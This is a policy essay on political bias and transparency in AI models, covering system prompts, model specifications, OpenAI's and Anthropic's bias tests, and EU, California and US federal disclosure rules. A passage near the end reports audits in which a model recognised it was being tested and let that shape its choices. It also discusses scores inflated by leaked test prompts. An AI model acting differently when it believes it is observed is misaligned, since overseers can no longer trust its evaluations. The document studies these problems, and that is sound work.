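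Even an accurate prompt can fail to reveal important behaviour. Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, although The Decoder found no such instruction in its prompt, which called for a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders". According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, identified xAI as its maker, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. If that is right, xAI never wrote the rule down because nobody there had decided on it. The company then changed the prompt and published the new wording.

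Anthropic publishes current and past system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps, but not for its Cowork and Code products, according to *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026). In August 2026, Willison quoted a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two of its own models. It instructs Claude to give "a fair, accurate account rather than sharing personal opinions" and to refer users to Anthropic's statement for anything further. Because the prompt is public, readers can judge whether referring users to Anthropic's own statement is even-handed, given that the company was a party to the dispute.

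OpenAI instead pledges never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. But the Model Spec also instructs the model to keep the text of system messages private by default, so users cannot check the pledge by asking to see them.

### Whether the model follows the specification

Anthropic and OpenAI keep private much of what lies between a specification and a model's answers. Anthropic writes that it may use some of its more specific guidelines "primarily during training without broad publication", although the constitution's principles must be able to account for them. OpenAI calls its document "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the training recipe. So neither company fully describes its post-training changes, the last item on the America First Policy Institute's list. Anthropic's traits come closer to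 a full description because they describe something the company rewards.

Outsiders have to judge mainly by how models behave, but models can depart from a published specification for innocent reasons. OpenAI writes its Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and it acknowledges that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, cannot cover every situation, and may generalise in ways nobody intended. These explanations are plausible, but a developer could offer any of them for a slanted answer. Outsiders can therefore learn more from how often violations occur and whether the developer corrects them than from any single violation.

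OpenAI has begun to measure how well its models follow its Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested the company's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 rules. Researchers wrote the conversations with the help of AI models and added a short note to each on what would count as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking then graded every answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was at least 6. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Part of the improvement over GPT-4o arises because OpenAI changed the Model Spec after training that model.

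These figures are of little use for judging political slant. The test has fewer than three conversations per rule on average, and a model that broke a rule half the time would still pass three conversations in a row one time in eight. Guo and Wolfe break the results down by the document's main sections, which are too broad to isolate political questions. They also used everyday requests, not attempts to trip the model up. The grader was also the top-scoring model, and it may have been lenient toward answers that followed its own reading of the rules. The researchers tested the grading notes on sample answers that people had already marked as compliant or not, but this might not catch such leniency. Guo and Wolfe warn readers not to take the absolute scores "too seriously".

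A model could also follow the document perfectly and still behave in ways that people dislike. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with those GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and agreement was high on the principle of objectivity. Political content was one of the areas where disagreements were concentrated. People may well share an ideal of objectivity but disagree about a particular answer on immigration.

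Chan proposes that developers report a test for every behaviour in their specification, or explain why they have none, and keep a public list of serious violations. He also wants them to describe their internal processes, including who is responsible for making sure the model follows the specification. He suggests hardware-signed attestation for system prompts, in which the computers running a model produce a signed proof that the live prompt matches the published one. This attestation would have revealed the discrepancy at xAI, though it might slow the model down.

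Chan also warns that his proposal could lead companies to write vaguer specifications, because they would have to show that their models follow them. A rule against recommending a policy, for example, is easier to test than a rule to "be fair", which no answer about the minimum wage clearly violates. OpenAI considers a rule good if one person can write an answer that another recognises as clearly following or breaking it. A law requiring specifications would need a similar standard, or companies could satisfy it with vague statements.

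A specification is least useful against a developer that means to deceive, since no company would announce that it had trained a model to favour one party. Companies can be franker in internal documents. In 2025 a whistleblower leaked Meta's 200-page rules for its chatbots, which permitted romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages only after journalists asked about them. The America First Policy Institute cites this case and wants legal protection for employees who report that a company has broken its transparency commitments. A public specification would give such employees a definite standard to compare with what they see at work.

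A developer's specification covers only the default behaviour. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to argue against affirmative action, and the person chatting with it may not know about the instruction. Chan suggests that companies building products on these models could publish their own specifications, which might be more useful to the public than the developer's.

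## The view that bias test results should be published

Some people want each developer to test its models for political bias by a public method and to publish the scores with every release. They reason that users see a model's answers, such as what ChatGPT says about the minimum wage, but not its training data or specification.

A bias test measures the combined effect of training and the system prompt, so no one has to separate the two. Publishing the scores doesn't expose annotators' politics or give rivals any training data. Anyone with access to the model can check the scores by asking it the same questions. But as supporters of publishing the data point out, a bad score doesn't show what caused it.

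OpenAI and Anthropic have both partly done this. They published their tests five weeks apart in the autumn of 2025, and both tests use open-ended requests instead of the multiple-choice questionnaires that earlier researchers favoured.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's researchers chose 100 topics from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. They wrote five questions on each, ranging from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative, for a total of about 500. On border policy, the charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one begins "Our country is being invaded". The neutral one is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The researchers also wrote a reference answer to each question to illustrate the Model Spec's standard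 of objectivity.

They then sorted the faults in their models' answers into five kinds, or axes. The examples below are invented replies to the question "Why do greedy corporations get away with paying starvation wages?"

| Axis | Reply with this fault |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Tells the user that the question is just a slogan |
| User escalation | "It's outrageous, and these companies should be ashamed" |
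| Personal political expression | "I think the minimum wage should be much higher" |
| Asymmetric coverage | Gives the views of unions and low-paid workers but not those of employers |
| Political refusal | "I can't discuss political topics" |

Finally, GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer, following written instructions. It listed the problems on each axis, scored each axis, and gave a final score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The researchers revised the instructions until the grader's scores on the reference answers looked right. The rubric is strict enough that even the reference answers score above zero.

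Among the older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors, which would be roughly 0.10 compared with o3 or 0.075 compared with GPT-4o. These scores are hard to interpret on their own because, if they are simple averages, a model could score 0.1 by being slightly biased on every question, or by answering nine out of ten perfectly and the tenth with the greatest possible bias. OpenAI's breakdown by question type is more helpful. The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation, while refusals and invalidation were rare.

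In every family of models, charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, though The Decoder noted that the gap appears smaller in GPT-5. The gap could mean that the models lean left and so agree more readily with a liberal user, or it could come from the wording of the questions. The liberal border question mentions racism and dying children, while the conservative one, after its opening, asks only why the country doesn't use the military to make its borders safer. If the liberal questions are generally more heated, they would reduce objectivity more even in a model with no political lean. A reader with all 500 questions could check whether they are.

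### Why the figure for all of ChatGPT is so small

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses show any sign of political bias. "All responses" includes every recipe, cover letter and piece of code, and OpenAI itself attributes the low rate partly to the rarity of politically slanted questions. The arithmetic is:

biased share of all responses = political share of all responses × biased share of political responses

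OpenAI did not publish either of the numbers on the right, but Anthropic has published something close to the first for its own product. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. ChatGPT's users may behave differently, and a conversation can contain many responses, but the figures show that the result depends heavily on the political share.

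| If political responses make up | then 0.01% of all responses equals |
|---|---|
| 5.75% of the total | 1 in 575 political responses |
| 0.51% of the total | 1 in 51 |
| 0.1% of the total | 1 in 10 |

The headline figure is consistent with both a bias rate of 1 in 575, which would be excellent, and a rate of 1 in 10, which would be a serious problem. It can also change with the share of conversations that are political, even if the model treats every political question the same way as before. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If the political share rose from 5.75% to 10%, the biased share of all responses would increase by about three-quarters.

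A developer could avoid these problems by reporting the rate of biased responses among political responses. It should also report the sample size and the cutoff score for a "sign" of bias, since even reference answers written by OpenAI's own researchers score above zero. A developer that found no biased responses would need to have checked about 30,000 responses to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. OpenAI gave neither the cutoff nor the sample size.

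### Anthropic's paired requests

OpenAI's grader compares each answer with a standard of objectivity, while the grader in Anthropic's method, Paired Prompts, compares two answers with each other. The researchers chose 150 topics in American politics, from 60 broad categories such as police reform and abortion, and wrote opposing positions on each. They then framed each pair of positions as nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories, requests for supporting research and questions such as "would you support…", which produced 1,350 pairs of prompts.

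Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three measures, which Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* sets out in detail.

- **Even-handedness:** the grader sees both answers and chooses between "A is better", "B is better" and "similarly helpful".
- **Opposing perspectives:** it rates each answer from 1, a direct and confident argument, to 5, an answer with so many qualifications that its position is hard to make out.
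- **Refusals:** it rates how far each answer complies with the request. Caveats and apologies don't count as refusing.

Suppose the two prompts are "Argue that the federal minimum wage should be raised" and "Argue that the federal minimum wage should not be raised". The model's first essay includes two statistics, a cleaner's weekly budget, and a quotation from an economist. In the second, the model writes that "some economists warn" of job losses, gives no figures, and ends by conceding that the evidence is mixed.

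For arguments, the grader compares the essays on evidence and persuasiveness, and the first essay is stronger on both. The researchers record the probability the grader gives to each option as well as its choice. Here the probabilities might be 0.62 for the first essay, 0.03 for the second and 0.35 for "similarly helpful". A pair passes if "similarly helpful" gets more than 0.5, so this one fails. For opposing perspectives, the researchers add the probabilities of a 4 and a 5 for each essay, then average the two totals. If the totals were 0.05 for the first essay and 0.55 for the second, the average would be 0.30. Neither essay counts as a refusal.

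The scores leave out some of what a critic would want to know. The average of 0.30 would be the same if the model had qualified both essays equally, but here it qualified only the conservative one. The even-handedness score also counts a failed pair the same way whichever side got the better essay. A model that scores 94% fails 81 of the 1,350 pairs. If the liberal essay was better in all 81, the model has a political slant, whereas an even split would suggest it is inconsistent. The percentages Anthropic reports don't distinguish these cases. But Anthropic has released the prompts and the grader's instructions, so anyone willing to pay to run the test can count how many failures favored each side.

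### Six models in different set-ups

Anthropic tested two of its own models and four from other companies in November 2025.

| Model | Even-handedness | Set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | Lowest thinking setting, no system prompt |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | Thinking on, with its system prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Extended thinking off, Claude.ai system prompt |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Extended thinking off, Claude.ai system prompt |
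| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | Low reasoning, no system prompt |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | With its system prompt |

The order of the top four models means little. With 1,350 pairs, sampling error alone is about 1.3 points either way for a score of 94%, and Anthropic warns that scores may vary between runs by more than its stated margins. Anthropic describes the four models as similarly even-handed.

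GPT-5's score is harder to interpret because Anthropic tested the models with different set-ups. Claude's system prompt told it to be balanced, in much the same terms as the test, while GPT-5 had no system prompt. Some of the five-point gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 may come from the prompt, although Gemini came first without one. Anthropic's rule of including system prompts where they were public is reasonable, but people who want test results published base their argument on what users encounter, and ChatGPT users encounter GPT-5 with its instructions.

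On the other measures, Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1, 3% for Sonnet 4.5 and almost none for Grok 4. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46% of its answers. Anthropic first reported 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected it to 35% eleven days later, moving it ahead of Grok 4 (34%) and Llama 4 (31%). Acknowledging opposing views more often isn't obviously better, since a student who asks for one side of a debate may not want the other side's points mixed in.

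### Scores in the 2026 system cards

Developers have since replaced the models in both tests. The natural place for updated scores is the system card, the report on training, tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic has assessed political bias in each of its models since February 2025.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, uses the same 1,350 pairs. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness, up from 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5, and the number of uneven pairs fell from about 69 to about 23. The gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. With the Claude.ai system prompt, the new model was about as even-handed as other recent Claude models. Three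 weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described it as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5.

Testing with and without the system prompt improves on the 2025 approach because it separates the effect of training from that of the prompt. The score without a prompt is also more relevant to businesses that build on the model with their own instructions. Comparisons between cards still need care, because Anthropic updates the test, which changes older models' scores. The 4.3-point difference between Sonnet 4.5's 94% in 2025 and Mythos 5.1's 98.3% therefore doesn't measure how much the models improved.

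In October 2026 Anthropic reported an even-handedness score of 99% for all three of its 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no number of prompt pairs, grader or margin of error for that score in the pages it checked. It ran its own small test, with a judge from outside Anthropic, and Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This is weak evidence, since even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 90%, but it shows that an outsider can try such a check with few resources. Anthropic has since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November.

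OpenAI gives the subject less prominence. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven safety points the company considers most important for the launch. They include cybersecurity, resistance to manipulation and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning, but not political bias. Readers of that overview cannot tell whether the improvement OpenAI reported for GPT-5 has lasted.

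### Companies as their own examiners

In both tests the developer chose the topics, wrote the rubric, supplied the grader and decided what to publish. GPT-5 Thinking graded its own answers along with those of OpenAI's other models. OpenAI says it built the evaluation "to test and train" its models. A model trained toward a rubric will tend to do well on it, even if people outside the company think the rubric is unfair. This is a bigger problem than it would be in an arithmetic test because, as Anthropic concedes, there is no agreed definition of political bias.

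Anthropic has some evidence to defend using its own model, Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. Sonnet 4.5 rated Gemini and Grok above Claude, so crude favouritism is unlikely. Anthropic also had other models regrade a sample of 250 prompt pairs. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, and Opus 4.1 did so in 94%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

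The 92% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 it was 0.55. Anthropic argues that human agreement is a better comparison, since uneven pairs are so rare. That is fair for judging consistency. But people may disagree about whether a pair of essays is balanced because of their politics, and using a grader that always gives the same verdict hides that disagreement without settling it.

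The two graders differed most over Llama 4, and Anthropic looked into why. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer stated only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, or in which both answers were helpful but one was clearly better argued. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's standard seems closer to what Anthropic means by even-handedness, but Llama 4's score of 66% depends partly on using it. The best scores are now uncertain for the same reason. Mythos 5.1 fails 1.7% of pairs, while two capable graders disagreed on 8% of pairs in 2025, so changing the grader could affect its score more than any further improvement in the model.

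The obvious remedy is outside testing, which Anthropic has made possible by releasing its test materials. It would be better, though, for outside testers to replace the grader and have people from both parties mark a sample.

### Balanced answers that are wrong

A model can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. If it writes two equally polished essays on the minimum wage but invents the statistics in one, the pair may well pass a bias test. Anthropic's rubric lists accuracy as a criterion for explanations, analysis and advice, but not for arguments, where the grader looks for reputable statistics and a compelling presentation. A grader might spot an invented figure, but the comparison is not meant to catch one.

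The test can also penalise honest answers. One type of task is to say what research supports a position. Where more or better research supports one side, accurate answers will differ in strength, and the grader may mark the pair as uneven. The model could then raise its score by padding the weaker case.

OpenAI's test partly avoids this, because it penalises one-sided coverage only where more than one viewpoint is legitimate, though OpenAI has not published the instructions its grader uses to decide that. Anthropic replies that factual accuracy is a separate aim for Claude, and that quite different measures of bias are possible. This is reasonable, but neither company reports an accuracy score on the same topics, so readers can't tell whether a model became more balanced by becoming less accurate.

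### American topics and single questions

Both tests are about American politics. Anthropic says it did not assess politics in other countries. OpenAI says early results show the same main axes of bias in other regions, and takes this as a sign that its framework works globally. But these biases could still be more or less common there, or favour a different side.

Even in the United States, the tests cover only some of what people ask. Anthropic gives every topic equal weight, and acknowledges that an ideal test might give more weight to the topics the public cares about most. During the midterms, most people who asked Claude about the elections wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. People asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote. A chatbot would often have to search the web to learn about a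 local judge, and OpenAI excluded answers that rely on web search from its evaluation. A model could therefore write equally good essays for and against gun control and still give a slanted summary of two candidates for a county court.

Anthropic's test also covers only one short prompt and one answer. In a longer conversation, a model might yield more readily to a liberal user who pushes back than to a conservative one, and the test would miss this. Anthropic described this as a limit of its first version. It has since used longer tests for other risks, in which one Claude model plays a user over many turns. In the Fable 5.1 card, the model gave a harmless answer to 99.3% of single risky messages about suicide and self-harm, but without a system prompt it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of longer conversations. The two tests use different scoring, so the gap isn't exact, but it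 is large enough to suggest that single questions miss many problems. Anthropic could use longer conversations to test for political bias too.

### Public prompts and secret prompts

OpenAI published ten of its roughly 500 questions and a shortened version of the grader's instructions that names the five axes but omits the text under each. Outsiders can understand the method from this but cannot repeat it. Anthropic published all of its prompts and instructions under a licence that allows anyone to reuse them.

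Full publication also has a drawback, because public prompts can end up in training data, either on purpose or through a web crawler, and inflate the scores. A developer could publish the full rubric and most of the prompts, and leave the rest with an outside body that keeps them private and replaces them regularly. If a model did much better on the public prompts than on the private ones, its training had probably prepared it for the test.

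Private prompts don't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In those cases the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimates how this changes the model's behaviour. The audits were not about politics, but a bare request to argue one side of an American controversy looks much like a test question, and a model that noticed might take more care to be balanced than it would with an ordinary user. Scoring real conversations, as OpenAI did for its 0.01% estimate, avoids this problem.

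## The view that governments should require disclosure

Most of what outsiders know about how developers shape their models' politics comes from documents that companies chose to publish, and companies can withdraw those documents or stop publishing them. OpenAI deleted its labelling instructions for InstructGPT, and most of the companies that Stanford's transparency index scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. Voluntary disclosure also puts the most open companies at a disadvantage, because critics can quote their published guidelines and rivals can copy them. Supporters of a legal duty to disclose want it to apply to developers whether or not they already publish their guidelines.

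The European Union and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, while the US federal government will buy a model only if the vendor provides information about it. The European and Californian rules cover preference data, but lawmakers were mostly concerned with copyright and privacy. The federal rules address political bias but don't mention preference data.

### A year without enforcement

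Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the training data for each new general-purpose model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce this until a year later. That year was a rough test of what companies do when a duty is not enforced.

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began, and Google released Gemini 3 that November. Both companies published only very brief descriptions of their training data, much as they had for earlier models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers, including a Swiss public project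 and a Polish volunteer project. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the law required, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) argued that companies were probably exploiting the gap before enforcement.

The number of summaries rose quickly as the deadline approached. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 by 7 August 2026, and the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. Some of the increase comes from new models and longer searching. But all six large companies that had published nothing in January now have at least one summary listed, which is good evidence that enforcement matters more than the duty itself.

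### Where preference data fits in the European template

The AI Act's Article 53(1)(d) calls for a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" and leaves the details to a template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. The law therefore covers preference data, but the template spreads it over several sections that require different levels of detail.

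| Type of preference data | Likely section | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by people the developer hired | Other sources of data | A narrative description |
| Judgments by an AI model | Synthetic data | The model's name if it is on the market; otherwise, information about it |
| Feedback from users | User data | Whether it was used, and from which products |
| A set bought from a data broker | Private datasets | The name if publicly known; otherwise, a general description |
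| A public set such as HH-RLHF | Public datasets | The name and a link, but only if the set is "large" |

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of that kind the developer used. A developer that trains on 1 trillion tokens of public text therefore has to name only datasets of more than 30 billion tokens. HH-RLHF, the best-known public preference dataset, has about 170,000 comparisons. Even at 1,000 tokens each, it would come to 170 million tokens, less than 1% of the threshold, so the developer could use it and mention it only in a general description of smaller datasets.

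The template also requires the total amount of text, but only as one of three ranges, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Writer, for example, could have used ten times as much fine-tuning text as it did, or none, and reported the same range.

The template has no field for annotation guidelines, who the annotators were, or how often they agreed. Its section on removing data covers illegal content but not the choices a developer makes to improve its model. The European Commission left these details out deliberately, to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The developer of the invented Lantern dataset could probably comply by writing that it had hired people to compare pairs of answers, and by naming the model that supplied the other labels. A critic would not learn that the filter had removed a quarter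 of the political pairs, or that annotators had to agree with staff to get the job.

These gaps follow from the purposes of the summary. The Commission wants it to help copyright holders, people whose personal data a developer has used, businesses that build on a model, and competitors. The Commission also wants it to help researchers study the risks and harms associated with the data, the purpose closest to studying political slant. The Commission can revise the template, and a field for the share of human-labelled data on political topics would fit the law's wording. Guidelines for annotators would be harder to add, because a developer could argue that they are not "content used for training".

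### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences in the section meant for human-labelled data. In them, OpenAI says that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, for example by hiring experienced professionals to produce data about office work. The summary does not mention comparisons or preferences, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone judged the model's answers about politics.

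The section on synthetic data is more useful. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources, so a researcher who found the same slant in GPT-6 Astra and one of those models would have reason to suspect that Astra inherited it. OpenAI also used specialised models, both its own and other companies', for purposes that may include instruction-following and safety, but it doesn't name them.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the types of text in the training corpus, but doesn't describe that data any further. In the section for human-labelled data, Anthropic mentions only physical texts it acquired, although Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists human annotation among the company's sources. Anthropic may have counted its annotators' work under private datasets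 from third parties, which it describes as covering "diverse domains and content types". The template requires the names of the models that produced synthetic data, but Anthropic gives only their kinds, such as large language models.

Anthropic discloses that it may train on data from its employees' use of internal models and on feedback that users send with the thumbs buttons. A technology company's staff are unlikely to have the same mix of political views as the public, so it would help to know how much of the data they supply and whether it includes judgments on political answers.

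The AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ and D+, and Claude Opus 5's got C and D+. These grades show how well a company filled in the template, not how much it revealed about post-training, so a developer could get an A+ and reveal nothing about its annotators. Blankvoort and colleagues built the scoring from 242 items drawn mainly from the template, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted by importance. The image company Bria did well partly because it trains only on licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data.

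The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it found none. They include IBM's Granite 4.1 and 4.2, even though IBM holds the record score on Stanford's transparency index. The list is preliminary and summaries are hard to find, so some of the missing ones may exist. Still, the list suggests that a company's willingness to answer researchers doesn't reliably predict whether it will meet a legal duty.

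### Enforcement in Europe

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

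The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter more for preference data than the summaries do, since a developer's staff and contractors know what the guidelines contain. The AI Accountability Lab cites a Euractiv report that the office is investigating compliance with the summary rule in particular.

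Preference data will probably have to wait. Before enforcement began, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the office was expected to start with issues such as safety and security. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The office also has plainer omissions to deal with first. The template explicitly requires a list of the main websites a developer has crawled, and in August the AI Accountability Lab found that no company had supplied one. Companies that leave out an item this specific are unlikely to volunteer much in a section that requires only a narrative description.

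### California's twelve items

California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) is shorter and in some ways broader. Since 1 January 2026, anyone offering Californians a generative AI system released in 2022 or later has had to post documentation about its training data. The law defines training to include fine-tuning. It also requires new documentation before each substantial modification, even if the change comes from fine-tuning alone.

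The developer has to provide a high-level summary of its datasets that covers twelve items. Three of them would reveal something about preference data.

- **Types of data points:** for a dataset with labels, this means the types of labels used. Lantern's developer would have to disclose "chosen" and "rejected".
- **Number of data points:** a general range is enough. Lantern has 40,000 comparisons.
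- **Cleaning and processing:** the developer has to disclose whether it modified the data and for what purpose. Lantern's developer would report that it removed unclear pairs, but not that the filter fell hardest on political ones.

The other items cover matters such as copyright, personal information, dates of collection, and whether the developer bought the data or used synthetic data. As in Europe, nothing in the list requires developers to disclose guidelines, information about annotators, or agreement rates.

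OpenAI's response shows how little a company may offer under such a law. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It mentions the people who write or judge answers only in the phrase "human trainers". The summary names no types of labels, and it describes processing as "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. It refers readers to the system cards for more information, but in the card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI (2026) describes the sources of its training data, including the human trainers, in a sentence nearly identical to the one in the summary. California has therefore obtained nothing about preference data from OpenAI that the company wasn't already publishing voluntarily.

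A court might find this filing inadequate, but the law sets no penalty of its own, so a challenge to it would probably have to rely on California's general consumer-protection law. xAI has also sued to stop California from enforcing the law, and a federal judge refused to block it while the case continues. On appeal, California has argued that the law advances "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

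### The federal government as a customer

A government can ask for information about the AI models it buys without passing a disclosure law. President Trump took this approach in July 2025 with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy.

- **Truth-seeking:** a model must answer factual questions truthfully. It must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
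- **Ideological neutrality:** a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers, unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, and issued the memo, known as M-26-04, in December 2025. It applies to every new contract for a language model, except in national security systems, where Vought only encourages its use. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

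Every seller has to supply an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Most large developers already publish the first three. The card would usually summarise how the developer trained the model, but Vought does not specify what the summary must contain, so OpenAI's sentence about human trainers might be enough.

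An agency that wants more can choose from a longer list of "enhanced" requests, which Vought suggests may be needed for public-facing models. One group, "Pre-Training and Post-Training Activities", covers system prompts, the types of output that filters block, tests in which people try to provoke bias, and anything the developer did that affects factual accuracy. It also covers training or development outside the United States and changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. Another group covers test results, including the vendor's own bias tests and how it ran them. Vought's example is a test using pairs of prompts on political topics, the method Anthropic had published the month before. If a company other than the original developer sells the model, the agency can also ask about any fine-tuning or system prompts that the seller added.

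None of these items names preference data, annotators or guidelines. An agency could argue that annotation counts as development, in which case Lantern's developer would have to report that three-quarters of its annotators live in the Philippines and Kenya. But a vendor could just as reasonably leave this information out.

| Information | EU template | California | M-26-04, enhanced list |
|---|---|---|---|
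| Preference comparisons | General description | Types of labels and approximate number | Not named |
| Annotation guidelines | No | No | Not named |
| Annotators | No | No | Possibly their country |
| Agreement between annotators | No | No | Not named |
| Filtering | Illegal content and copyright opt-outs | Whether and why | Only if it affects factual accuracy |
| Labels from AI models | Names of models on the market | Whether the developer used synthetic data | Not named |
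| System prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Results of bias tests | No | No | Yes |
| Who receives the information | The public | The public | The agency |

The memo does not require an agency or a vendor to publish what the vendor gives the agency, so a citizen who uses a government chatbot may learn nothing about how its developer trained it.

Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This advice is sensible, because anyone with the weights could run the model without paying for it. The advice would probably also rule out requiring developers to hand over a reward model, but a developer could still run its reward model on the agency's own pairs of essays.

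Under the memo, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment in the contract, and can end the contract if the vendor will not correct a violation.

### Disclosure as a partial defence

The neutrality principle bans developers from intentionally building political judgments into a model, but its exception for judgments that are readily accessible to the user gives developers a reason to publish them. For example, a company that tells its annotators to prefer answers that recommend raising the minimum wage could link to that guideline from the chat window. It can then argue that the judgment is readily accessible and that the ban does not apply.

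This defence is only partial, because the principle also requires the model itself to be neutral, with no exception for disclosure. An agency could accept that the company had been open about its guideline and still reject the model for not being neutral.

The order does not define "readily accessible" either. A short guideline or system prompt that a user can open with one click would probably qualify, but a million published comparisons might not, since nobody could find the judgment by reading them. If so, the exception favors publishing guidelines and specifications over publishing data.

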